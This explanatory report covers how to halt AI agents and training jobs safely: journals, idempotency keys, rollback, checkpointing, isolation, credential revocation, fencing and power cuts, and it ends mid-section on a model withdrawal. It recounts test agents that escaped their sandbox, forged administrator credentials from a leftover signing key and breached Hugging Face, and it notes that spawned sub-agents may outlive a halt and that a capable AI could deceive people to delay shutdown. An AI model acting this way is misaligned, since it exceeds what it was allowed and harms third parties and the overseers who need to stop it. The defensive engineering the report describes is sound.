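Suppose an agent program pays a supplier's $4,000 invoice and its process dies before it saves the result. If the program keeps a journal, recording what it is about to do before each outside action and what happened afterward, the journal will have an entry for the start of the payment but none for the end. This narrows the uncertainty from everything the agent did that day to one payment. But the journal would look the same whether the process died before or after sending the payment, so it can't show whether the payment was sent.

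*Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents and includes a small test of how much a journal helps. The test ran a six-stage job and killed the agent's process just after an outside service had committed the third stage. Without a journal, the restarted agent began again and repeated three stages in each of six runs, for 18 duplicates. With a cautious journal, the agent repeated nothing and paused at the stage with the unknown result until the caller chose to retry. A journal combined with an idempotency key produced no duplicates.

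An idempotency key is a unique label that the program sends with a request. The payment company stores the key with the payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the original result and doesn't pay again. The program has to write the key in its journal before it sends the request, because retrying with a new key after a crash would cause a second payment.

If an AI agent's program restarts by prompting the model for the next step, the model may request the same payment with a slightly different memo line, which would change a key calculated from the request. The program should resend the stored request without calling the model.

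| Where the process dies | Has the money moved? | Resending with the same key | Looking up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request leaves | No | Makes the payment | Finds nothing |
| While the request is in transit | Not yet | Results in one payment | Finds nothing, but may find a payment later |
| After the company pays | Yes | Returns the original result | Finds the payment |
| After the reply arrives, before the program saves it | Yes | Returns the original result | Finds the payment |

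The difference between the last two columns matters in an emergency. Resending prevents a double payment, but it will make the payment if the money hasn't already moved. An operator who stopped the agent because its payments were wrong needs to find out what happened without paying anyone.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested these two abilities separately. The experiment replayed 96 recorded model responses through an agent runtime and injected faults such as crashes and lost replies, in 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. In 200 trials involving a crash or a repeated request, simple setups repeated the action 117 times. The full setup, with a journal, idempotency keys and a lookup after each crash, never repeated it. When Xu switched off only the lookup, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came just after the action, the runtime couldn't determine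 whether the action had happened.

With full protection, the runtime ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest setup, or 3 operations a second on the Windows machine. Many agents take several seconds over each step, so this would rarely delay them. The protection also left actions unresolved when Xu made the saving of records fail. The runtime would not mark an action as complete without its record, so 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

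Xu built both the runtime and the service it acted on, and the thousands of trials reuse only 24 cases. The counts therefore demonstrate the mechanism well but are a poor guide to how often it would work in a real company. In the same trials, requests with a precondition, such as "close this case if it is open", never took effect twice, even without a key, because the service rejected the repeat.

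Some uncertainty remains whatever the program does. The payment company may not offer keys or lookups. It may discard old keys, which matters if the emergency lasts for days. A lookup may find nothing because the request is still on its way. In these cases someone has to wait, check the bank statement or call the supplier.

If the payment went out and was wrong, the only remaining option is a compensating action, in this case asking for the money back. Programmers can plan for this with a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes as a long transaction broken into small ones, each paired with an operation that can undo its effects. If the fourth step fails, the program undoes the third, then the second, then the first. A compensating action can also crash, so it needs its own journal entry and key.

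Undoing a step doesn't always restore the earlier situation. The supplier in the example may already have shipped the goods. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents have acted at once, reversing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* also criticizes an earlier system for having a language model choose the compensating operation and its inputs, since the model may invent them.

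### Two-phase commit and the transaction in doubt

Where two systems both support it, two-phase commit can keep them from disagreeing in the first place. Suppose a program has to remove 50 boxes from one warehouse's database and add them to another's. A coordinator, which may be part of that program, proceeds in two phases:

1. It asks both databases to prepare. Each checks that it can make the change, saves the change to disk and promises to commit on request.
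2. If both agree, the coordinator records the decision to commit and sends it to both. If either refuses or doesn't answer, it tells both to roll back.

Suppose an operator kills the coordinator after both databases have prepared but before either has received the decision. Neither database can safely act alone, because if one commits and the other rolls back, the records would show 50 boxes too many or too few. The transaction is "in doubt" until the coordinator returns or an administrator resolves it by hand.

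After a transaction is prepared, it can only be committed or rolled back, according to PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions*. Crunchy Data's *PREPARE TRANSACTION* explains that restarting the database doesn't remove the transaction, because its state is on disk. The transaction also keeps its locks on the records concerned. In extreme cases, a forgotten prepared transaction can force the whole database to shut down. Crunchy Data advises administrators to leave the feature off unless they have software that tracks prepared transactions and closes them promptly.

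An immediate halt of one agent program can freeze records in databases that nobody meant to stop. A graceful halt would usually avoid this, because the coordinator needs only moments to send its decision. If the coordinator is already dead, the safest repair is to find its recorded decision and apply it to both databases. If an administrator guesses instead, the databases may end up disagreeing, which two-phase commit is meant to prevent.

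Two-phase commit is rarely available outside a company's own databases. An email service, for example, has no "prepare" command. Card payments come closest, since a shop can reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later.

### Research on undo for agents

Another approach is to hold back whatever can't be undone until the end of the task. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that does this. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. The reservations can be canceled, perhaps for a fee, so the layer lets them through at once and records how to cancel them. The email can't be unsent, so the layer holds it and gives the agent a placeholder reply saying that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, the layer cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

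The test of Atomix used 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated online shop, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a 30 percent chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a failure after the action took effect but before the reply came back. Atomix finished 57 percent of the tasks with no duplicate or leftover effects. Six of the seven alternatives, including compensation alone, did so for 0 to 7 percent.

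The remaining alternative, replaying the task from a checkpoint, succeeded on 53 percent of tasks, or 16 compared with 17 for Atomix, so the test doesn't show that Atomix recovers better. Atomix's advantage is in handling actions that can't be undone. In a separate test, it blocked all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones, though this depends on its builders having classified the action correctly.

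For an emergency halt, holding actions back is more useful than undoing them. An operator who kills the agent before the task ends also stops every email still in the queue, as long as nothing restarts the job and releases them. The tests don't establish how well this works when the Atomix process itself dies, because the faults affected individual tool calls, and only small unit tests covered crash protection. An agent also can't hold back an email if it needs the reply to continue.

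*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same delay to check the whole task before releasing any outside action. For example, an agent might read a log containing a secret key, summarize it, and prepare a chat message from the summary. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message may leak the key. In 45 constructed tasks of this sort, ordinary execution always ended in a forbidden action. Techniques adapted from existing defenses prevented this in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. Cordon also undid local changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds across only five test sequences. Once it has released an outside action, it can only keep records that help someone compensate for it.

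Little of this research has reached the agents people use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence of recovery in 50 systems. Of the 38 that weren't research prototypes, none offered a way to compensate for an agent's actions in outside systems.

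Hapuarachchi also collected 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 and partially in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. One person used the undo command in Aider, a coding agent, and lost their own uncommitted work along with the agent's bad edit. In another report, Kilo Code's revert function undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents.

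These figures greatly overstate how often recovery fails, because most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, and people seldom file one when undo works. Comparing the features is more informative, since some version of this bias affects them all. Logs had the best results, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no failures. They don't restore anything themselves, but they let a person see what happened and repair the damage.

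### How much training a halt destroys

A training job has almost no outside effects to undo, so the main loss is computing time. Engineers control it through the interval between checkpoints. Let δ be the time the job pauses to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures, and T the interval. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the job's time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further share T/(2M). The total is smallest when the two shares are equal:

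**T ≈ √(2δM)**

This is the Young–Daly rule, which *SPARe* (2026) traces to papers from 1974 and 2006. If saving takes 1 minute and failures come every 3 hours, T is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. An immediate halt at a random moment destroys about 9.5 minutes of work on average. On 16,384 chips, that is roughly 2,600 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the lost work costs about $8,000, which is small if the halt stops something dangerous.

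Saving before a graceful halt would take one minute and use about 270 chip-hours. The grace period has to be at least that long. Kubernetes' default of 30 seconds would end the save halfway through, so the job needs to keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete.

Three hours is a realistic figure for a cluster of this size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. On the Korean cluster that supplied Lablup's own data, which used 504 chips to train a model in late 2025, runs ended abnormally about every 56 hours and saving took only 18 to 32 seconds. The rule gives an interval of 45 to 60 minutes for that cluster, but the engineers used 134 minutes for most of the job and 199 at one stage.

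The 134-minute interval between checkpoints did little harm. Lablup estimates the total overhead from saving and lost work at 2.2 percent. When the engineers shortened the interval to 82 minutes in the last phase, the overhead was 1.8 percent, against a theoretical minimum of 1.7 percent. The average abnormal stop destroyed about an hour of work, and reloading took another 33 minutes. Some stops that operators ordered came just after a checkpoint and lost only 3 to 6 minutes of work, while some unexpected failures lost 2 to 3 hours.

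Other large jobs fall in the same range. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on training a model with a trillion parameters, also derives the Young–Daly formula and gives an interval of 48 minutes. The formula is less suitable when restarting takes longer than redoing the lost work. *SPARe* gives another formula for that case. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart and a 1-minute save, it recommends a checkpoint every 8.5 minutes, while Young–Daly would recommend one every 6.

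*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, cut the pause in training for each checkpoint from 13 seconds to 0.02 on 16,384 chips. Its system does this by copying the state in the background while training continues. With a pause that short and failures every 3 hours, the Young–Daly rule would recommend a checkpoint every 21 seconds, though the system can save one after every training step.

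These fast checkpoints suit the failure of a few machines, because a replacement can fetch its state from others nearby. They may not help if somebody cuts the power to the whole site, since copies held only in memory would also be lost. Meta's system for 100,000 chips has a similar gap. A group of chips that fails can copy the latest state directly from a healthy group, but according to Salpekar and colleagues, the job writes to permanent storage only every 100 steps, at about 20 seconds a step. An immediate halt of everything would destroy 17 minutes of work on average, or about 28,000 chip-hours. Engineers plan for failures far more often than for deliberate shutdowns, so it's worth checking before an emergency how much work would be lost in a full stop.

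### Preserving evidence

Cutting the power in an emergency can make it much harder for investigators to work out what the system did, because it erases the machine's memory, which holds running processes, network connections and encryption keys. For an agent, memory may also hold the model's latest outputs, tool calls in progress and log entries that haven't reached the disk. *Incident Response*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, describes powering off a compromised machine as the most common mistake in the field. SANS, a security training organization, has published the view that pulling the plug first is outdated and can destroy valuable evidence.

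The security blog post *Pulling the Plug in 2005* (TaoSecurity, 2005) quotes, with some disbelief, an article that recommended pulling the plug to prevent an intruder's clean-up script from altering the evidence. The recommendation doesn't account for evidence in memory, but the worry about clean-up code is sound. Lynda.com's *Incident Response: Evidence Collection in Windows* warns that an ordinary shutdown changes the disk even on a healthy computer, because it gives programs time to write files. An agent program's shutdown handler might delete temporary files or replace a long session history with a summary.

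A graceful save can also preserve a fault. In training, one faulty chip can produce a wrong gradient (the calculated adjustment to the weights), and Wan and colleagues note that a single such gradient can contaminate the model on every machine. Salpekar and colleagues traced one such case to 32 parameters out of 2 trillion that had suddenly jumped to enormous values. They took several hours to several days to find the cause of such faults. If an operator orders a save in the meantime, the newest checkpoint will contain the damage, and a restart will load it.

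The same can happen to an agent whose saved memory includes the malicious instruction that made it misbehave. The remedy is to keep older copies and treat the newest as suspect, but this takes storage space. In Lablup's cluster, storage use grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints.

The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights and telemetry wouldn't necessarily cover the contents of memory. Serving requests doesn't normally change a model's weights, so the telemetry would be more useful than the weights after an incident in a running service.

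A snapshot taken from outside the system avoids most of these problems. Many cloud servers are virtual machines, which share a physical computer under the control of a program called a hypervisor. The operator can proceed like this:

1. The hypervisor pauses the virtual machine. None of the software inside runs any further, including shutdown handlers and clean-up scripts.
2. The hypervisor copies the machine's memory, processor state and disks to storage that the machine can't reach.
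3. An investigator calculates a hash of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy later.
4. The operator deletes the virtual machine's access to the network and ends it without resuming it.

Pausing takes effect almost at once, so a harmful agent doesn't have to keep running while the operator copies its memory. Copying can take longer. A server with 2 terabytes of memory, as in Lablup's cluster, would need at least a minute and a half over a 200-gigabit connection. For a physical machine without a hypervisor, Portland State University advises isolating the machine, collecting the most short-lived data first, and cleaning up only afterwards. That collection has to run on the suspect machine, which is a disadvantage if someone has tampered with it.

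An ordinary snapshot of a virtual machine covers only that machine, and it may miss the memory of an AI chip that the machine controls directly, including the conversation caches stored there. Some cloud services also encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it, which protects customers' secrets but makes the copy useless without the key. A readable copy contains every password and customer record that was in memory, so the company has to guard it as carefully as the original.

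## Isolation: cutting network, credentials and power

Isolation stops a system from reaching or changing anything outside itself, while termination ends its process. An operator can do either without the other. An isolated agent may keep generating text and requesting tool calls, but any call to something outside its machine fails. After an agent is terminated, a password it gave to another program may still work.

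Isolation can be as fast as an immediate halt and much easier on the system's own data. Suppose the agent that corrects customer records starts writing wrong addresses. The operator could proceed like this:

1. Cut the agent's access to the customer database and block its network traffic. If both cuts work, the wrong corrections stop within seconds.
2. Give the agent program another minute to finish its journal and close its files.
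3. Copy whatever investigators will need.
4. End the process.

SIGKILL would have stopped the corrections just as quickly but destroyed any records the program had not yet saved. An ordinary graceful halt would have kept those records but let the agent write more wrong addresses during the grace period.

The benefit is limited to the machine itself. For everything outside it, isolation is an immediate halt. A database migration stays half finished, and if the agent program sent a payment request just before the block, it never learns the result. A program that keeps its records on another company's server can't save them there after the block, so the operator may want to leave one connection open to a log that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions.

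### Blocking the network

Operators usually cut network access with a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic. The rule should be enforced outside the machine, for instance in the cloud provider's network, because an agent with administrator rights could remove a rule stored on the machine itself. Operators also have to keep their own access to the machine, or they may lock themselves out.

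A new firewall rule may leave existing connections open, because many firewalls check their rules only when a connection starts and then let the rest of its traffic through. An agent may therefore keep changing records through a database connection it opened before the operator added the rule. To cut that connection, the operator also has to clear the firewall's list of open connections or detach the machine's virtual network card.

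The effect on the database depends on how the firewall blocks the traffic. If the firewall silently discards it, the database does not detect that the agent is disconnected. Any transaction the agent had open stays open and keeps its locks on the records. With default settings, PostgreSQL on Linux waits two hours before testing an idle connection, then sends nine probes 75 seconds apart, so the locks may remain for about 2 hours and 11 minutes. If the firewall instead sends a reset to both ends, the database normally discards the unfinished transaction and releases the locks right away. An administrator can get the same result by ending the agent's session in the database.

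Indirect routes are harder to close. If the isolated machine can still reach an internal service that has internet access, the agent may be able to send data out through that service. Address lookups can also carry data out, because the agent can put the data in the name it looks up.

### Revoking credentials

Revoking an agent's credential works even when nobody knows where the agent is running, because the service the agent is trying to use refuses its requests. How soon this takes effect depends on how the service checks credentials.

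Some services look up a key in a list on every request, so deleting the key blocks the next request. Others accept signed tokens. A signed token is a short piece of data containing the holder's identity and permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service can verify the signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but the service gets no notice when a token is revoked.

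Say an agent receives a token at 2:00 that is valid for an hour, and the operator revokes the agent's account at 2:10. The issuer will not give the agent another token, but a service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept the existing one until 3:00. At one call a second, the agent can make 3,000 more calls. If the agent renews its token each time it expires, a revocation at a random moment takes effect after half the token's lifetime on average, which is 30 minutes here.

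| How the service checks | How long the agent can continue | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the credential on every request | Until its next request | If the lookup fails, so does the service |
| Looks it up and reuses the answer for five minutes | Up to 5 minutes | A short delay remains |
| Accepts a signed one-hour token without checking back | Up to an hour | The delay is long |
| Accepts a signed five-minute token without checking back | Up to 5 minutes | Agents renew 12 times as often |
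| Rejects every token signed with the old key | Until the service drops that key | All other users need new tokens too |

A company can mix these methods. It makes sense for a payment service to check back on every request, while a service that only displays a product catalog can tolerate an hour's delay.

Databases often check a password only at login. In PostgreSQL, barring an account from logging in doesn't end its open sessions. The administrator should bar new logins before ending those sessions, because otherwise the program could reconnect in between.

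An agent that has the issuer's signing key can make its own tokens, so revoking them one at a time achieves little. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in one OpenAI test found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves a new administrator credential. Other agents had obtained access tokens valid for a year. When an agent has the signing key, the company has to replace the key, which interrupts everyone who holds a token made with it.

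### Fencing off a machine that may still be alive

A related problem arises in a cluster of computers when the machine in charge of some shared data stops responding. The other machines can't detect whether it has crashed, frozen or lost its connection. If they put a second machine in charge and the first one resumes, both will write to the same data.

The remedy is fencing, in which the storage rejects writes from a machine that the cluster has declared dead. For example, a company might have two machines, A and B, that can each run its billing. A lock service puts one in charge, gives it a number, and requires it to renew its claim every 30 seconds.

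1. At 12:00:00, A renews its claim under number 7. It reads a customer's balance of $100 and prepares to add a $20 charge.
2. A freezes before it can write the new balance.
3. At 12:00:30, A's claim expires. The lock service puts B in charge and gives it number 8.
4. B sends its number to the storage, which from then on refuses any lower number.
5. B reads the balance of $100, adds the $20 charge, subtracts a $50 payment that has just arrived, and writes $70.
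6. At 12:01:00, A resumes exactly where it stopped and tries to write $120 under number 7. The storage refuses.

Without the numbers, A's late write would have replaced $70 with $120, and the customer's payment would have disappeared from the balance. Step 4 has to come before step 5 because if B read the balance before registering its number, A's write could still arrive between the two steps.

Some clusters fence a machine by cutting its power through a remote-controlled switch. Engineers call this STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". It works even with storage that can't check numbers. But if two machines lose contact, each may try to switch the other off, so the cluster needs a third vote to decide between them.

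This can also happen with AI agents, because some hosted services start a replacement when an agent's loop appears to have crashed. If every run of a task has a number, the customer database can refuse the run that the service has replaced. An operator can also use fencing as a kill switch by raising the required number to 9 and not assigning 9 to any run. The database then refuses every run of the task, including copies the operator doesn't know about. This protects only storage that checks the numbers. An email provider won't check them, so the company would have to send the agent's email through a gateway that does.

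### Delegated agents

An agent may give parts of its task to other agents, start programs in the background or schedule work for later. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticizes a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as stopping a single entity. The essay says, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." It promotes its author's own catalog of controls and offers no tests of them, but the same is true of ordinary Linux programs, where killing a parent process does not by itself stop the processes it started.

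Suppose the records agent has delegated work to three other agents. One runs on the same machine, one runs on another company's service with its own login, and one will start at 6 p.m. Stopping the whole service on the records agent's machine ends the first but doesn't affect the other two. Each of the three may also delegate, and if every agent starts three more, the records agent has 39 descendants after three levels.

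When AI agents can start other agents, an operator who stops them one by one may never catch up. It is better to first block them from starting new agents, then stop the existing ones using a list kept by a separate program.

Expiring credentials can make the list of agents less important. Suppose each delegated agent has a credential that expires after one minute unless a service under the operator's control renews it. To stop all the agents, the operator doesn't have to find them, only refuse every renewal, and within a minute none of those credentials works. But if the renewal service breaks down, it cuts off every healthy agent too, perhaps in the middle of something dangerous to interrupt. The method also covers only credentials that the operator issued, so an agent that has found or created another one can continue.

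### Stopping the OpenAI agents in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI had a chance to stop the test two weeks earlier, on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted the company to agents scanning its internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking, which would help explain the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that another internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission a month before the alert.

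A halt on June 27 might only have delayed the break-in. On July 5, after the agents' activity had disabled an internal service, responders discovered that somebody had gained administrator rights over it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and put it back online. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and the agents were on the internet again on July 8.

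The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and in under 13 hours they went from one program on one server to administrative access across several clusters. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and could not reach their processes, so it stopped the intrusion by cutting off their access to its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company closed the weaknesses, removed the intruder from its clusters, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. Any victim can do this without knowing who the attacker is, provided it can find the machines and credentials involved.

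To find them, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

OpenAI's responders started stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC on July 19, five and a half hours after an alert arrived at 12:03. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, and one agent created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

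OpenAI had found credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment OpenAI realized the two companies were investigating the same incident.

The full shutdown took another nine days. On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and at first denied all outgoing traffic from the research environment involved. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of models that had done most of the damage, and it locked away their weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference for the main model and models derived from it. It then found one more version from the same family still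 in light use and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code in its test environment to run inside virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it prohibits indirect routes to the internet through shared services. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once, and software to end a test if the people on call don't respond.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for responders is probably more useful, because it makes stopping the default. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

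### Cutting the power

Cutting the power can stop an AI system that resists every software command, but engineers design data centers to keep running when the grid fails. An *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual backup system, in which batteries take over instantly and supply the servers until a generator starts. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. This equipment responds the same way whether a storm or a government order has cut the supply.

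Batteries and generators kept data centers running in the two grid disconnections that Colgan and colleagues cite. To stop the servers, the power has to be cut between them and this backup supply, which normally requires the operator's cooperation. An operator who cooperates can also shut the servers down in an orderly way and preserve the evidence in their memory. A cut at the grid is therefore most likely to be needed when the operator can't or won't help, and then the generators will probably keep running.

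Legal obstacles can also delay a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, not a civilizational emergency in which officials might quickly disregard those obstacles. Officials would first have to find the building, and a contested court order could easily take longer than the 13 hours OpenAI's agents took to spread through Hugging Face's clusters. A capable AI system could delay the shutdown further by deceiving the people who would otherwise order it.

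Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies* quotes a Reuters report that PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, wants to make data centers switch to their own generators when electricity runs dangerously short. This would give grid operators more control over data centers and leave more power for everyone else, but it wouldn't shut down the computers, which would keep running on the generators.

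### What happens to the grid

The electricity produced on a grid has to match the electricity used at every moment. When a large customer suddenly disconnects, power stations briefly produce too much. The frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (cycles per second), and the voltage rises because less power is flowing through the lines. According to NERC, planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for the loss of so much demand at once.

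Data centers in northern Virginia have dropped off the grid in large numbers several times. On July 10, 2024, a faulty power line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centers had equipment that counted the dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and roughly 1,260 megawatts stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect those sites by hand. The grid's frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes.

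The largest such event in PJM's history came on July 22, 2026. According to the preliminary timeline in Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a power line failed at 7:56 a.m. and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The voltage rose as a result, and 67 seconds later another 1,099 megawatts of demand switched over. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves and nearly 4 percent of the demand on its grid. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, and experts told McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, that the disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago.

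PJM reports no significant effects on reliability, and operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, when the standard allows 30. Most places could therefore manage the loss of a single large site, but they might not manage a wider shutdown order. Dominion, the local utility, puts the combined maximum demand of northern Virginia's two main data center areas at about 6,400 megawatts, according to figures in Wharton's presentation. The two areas may not peak together, but cutting off both at their peaks would remove about 1.7 times as much demand as the July event.

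Many sites drop out together partly because their designs are alike. Engineers set the equipment to switch to batteries early because switching costs a data center almost nothing, while a server failure is expensive. According to POWER Magazine, the industry then copied the same designs from campus to campus. PJM's officials complain that the data centers disconnect too soon, over faults that the grid has already cleared correctly.

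NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert issued in May, advised grid operators to set up direct communication with data centers and give them instructions in emergencies, but NERC can't penalize anyone for ignoring the advice. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards by the end of the year. PJM said in August that these standards would not specify which voltage and frequency disturbances a data center must withstand, and that it expected those requirements in 2027. NERC and PJM sent the commission separate proposals in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

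A software halt can disturb the grid too. A busy AI chip draws far more power than an idle one, so killing every job on a large campus at once would suddenly remove a lot of demand, even with the power still connected. Bringing everything back at once is risky because demand would jump, and NERC recommends agreeing in advance on how fast large customers may reconnect.

Anyone who orders several large sites to shut down should warn the grid operator and have the sites reduce their power demand in steps. This takes extra minutes, but the delay is much less dangerous if someone has already cut off the AI system's network access and credentials.

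## Notifying the people and systems that depend on it

Parties other than the grid operator may also need to know about a halt. An AI service can have millions of downstream dependents, and if nobody tells them it has stopped, they have to infer it from what breaks. A program that gets no reply can't distinguish a service that is gone for weeks from one that is briefly overloaded, and the sensible response differs between the two.

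| Who | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Client programs | A clear error, advice on retrying, and whether the last request took effect | With the first failed call |
| Users | What stopped, what happened to their work, and what they can use instead | As soon as they would notice |
| Companies that resell the model | The same, in a form they can pass on | Before their own customers' calls fail, if possible |
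| Operators of critical services | Time to switch to a fallback, and a guess at how long they will need it | Before the halt, if a warning is safe |
| Authorities | What stopped, when, and what is still running | After somebody has checked |

A hospital that uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency belongs in the fourth row. If the model stops, nurses have to read the messages themselves, and finding enough nurses may take ten minutes. During that time a message about chest pain could go unread, and an apology on a website afterwards wouldn't help that patient.

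The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to confirm a halt to authorities. Authorities can usually wait a little longer for a more reliable answer, and a hasty confirmation can be misleading, as Cruise's first accounts of its accident were.

### Error codes and GOAWAY

A service can only send an error if part of it is still running. If an operator cuts the power to the whole service, each call hangs until the client times out. It is better to halt the model's servers and leave the gateway running, so that it can answer every request with a short, fixed error message.

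HTTP, the protocol that carries most requests to AI services, has numbered codes for these replies, and the usual one for a halted service is 503. The server can add a Retry-After header giving either a number of seconds or a date. "Retry-After: 120" means the client should wait two minutes. If 10,000 clients get the same number at the same moment, they all retry in the same second, so a careful operator varies the number. Spreading the values between 120 and 240 seconds reduces the rate to about 83 retries a second.

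Because a 503 invites retries, other codes may fit better when nobody knows how long the halt will last:

| Code | Standard meaning | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| 503 with Retry-After | Temporarily unavailable | A short halt with a known end |
| 403 | Forbidden | A suspended account |
| 404 | Not found | A withdrawn model, though a misspelled model name gives the same code |
| 410 | Gone, probably for good | A permanent withdrawal |
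| 451 | Unavailable for legal reasons | A halt ordered by a government |

Client software normally treats the last four as final and doesn't retry.

These codes answer one request at a time. HTTP/2, which carries many requests over one connection, also has a GOAWAY message for closing the connection. It contains the number of the last request that the server may have acted on. Suppose a client has sent requests 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 (clients use odd numbers) and receives a GOAWAY with the number 5. The server has not acted on 7 or 9, so the client can safely send them to another server, even if they are payments. Requests 1, 3 and 5 may still finish. If the connection closes before the reply to request 5 arrives, the client doesn't know whether that request took effect.

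A draining server usually sends GOAWAY twice. The first message contains the highest possible stream number, so that the client stops sending new requests but those already on their way aren't rejected. After at least one round trip, the server sends a second GOAWAY with the number of the last stream it accepted. A server that receives SIGKILL can't send either message.

GOAWAY works well for moving work between servers but poorly for announcing that a service has halted, because the client normally responds by opening a new connection at once. If there is a load balancer between the server and the client, the message also won't get past it.

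Some halts produce no error code. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, when Fable 5's safety filters block a request, the server returns code 200, which means success, and marks the refusal in a separate field. This is defensible, since the server worked as designed. But if an operator tightened the filters until they blocked every request, a customer's monitoring that counted only error codes would show the service as healthy.

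### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is code on the client's side that stops calling a service that keeps failing. It is in one of three states:

- **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
- **Open:** after, say, five failures in a row, the breaker rejects every call immediately and doesn't contact the service.
- **Half-open:** after a minute, the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens for another minute.

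Billing software that calls a model a thousand times an hour and tries each call three times would send 3,000 useless requests during an hour's halt. With this breaker, it would send about 65. It would also stop waiting for replies that won't come. That may matter more to the company, because a program with hundreds of calls hanging can run out of memory or connections and cause other work to fail.

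Developers need to choose what the breaker covers, because one breaker for a whole provider would cut off the provider's working models as soon as one model failed. A breaker that checks the error code can open immediately on a 404 or 451 instead of waiting for five failures.

After an emergency halt, automatic trial calls can bring back the full load before the operator intends it. If the operator briefly turns the service on to test it, the calls may succeed and cause thousands of breakers to close. If the halt was for safety, the client's breaker should stay open until a person closes it, just as a machine's emergency stop stays engaged until someone resets it.

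### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented withdrawal of a large AI model so far involved hardly any of this preparation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

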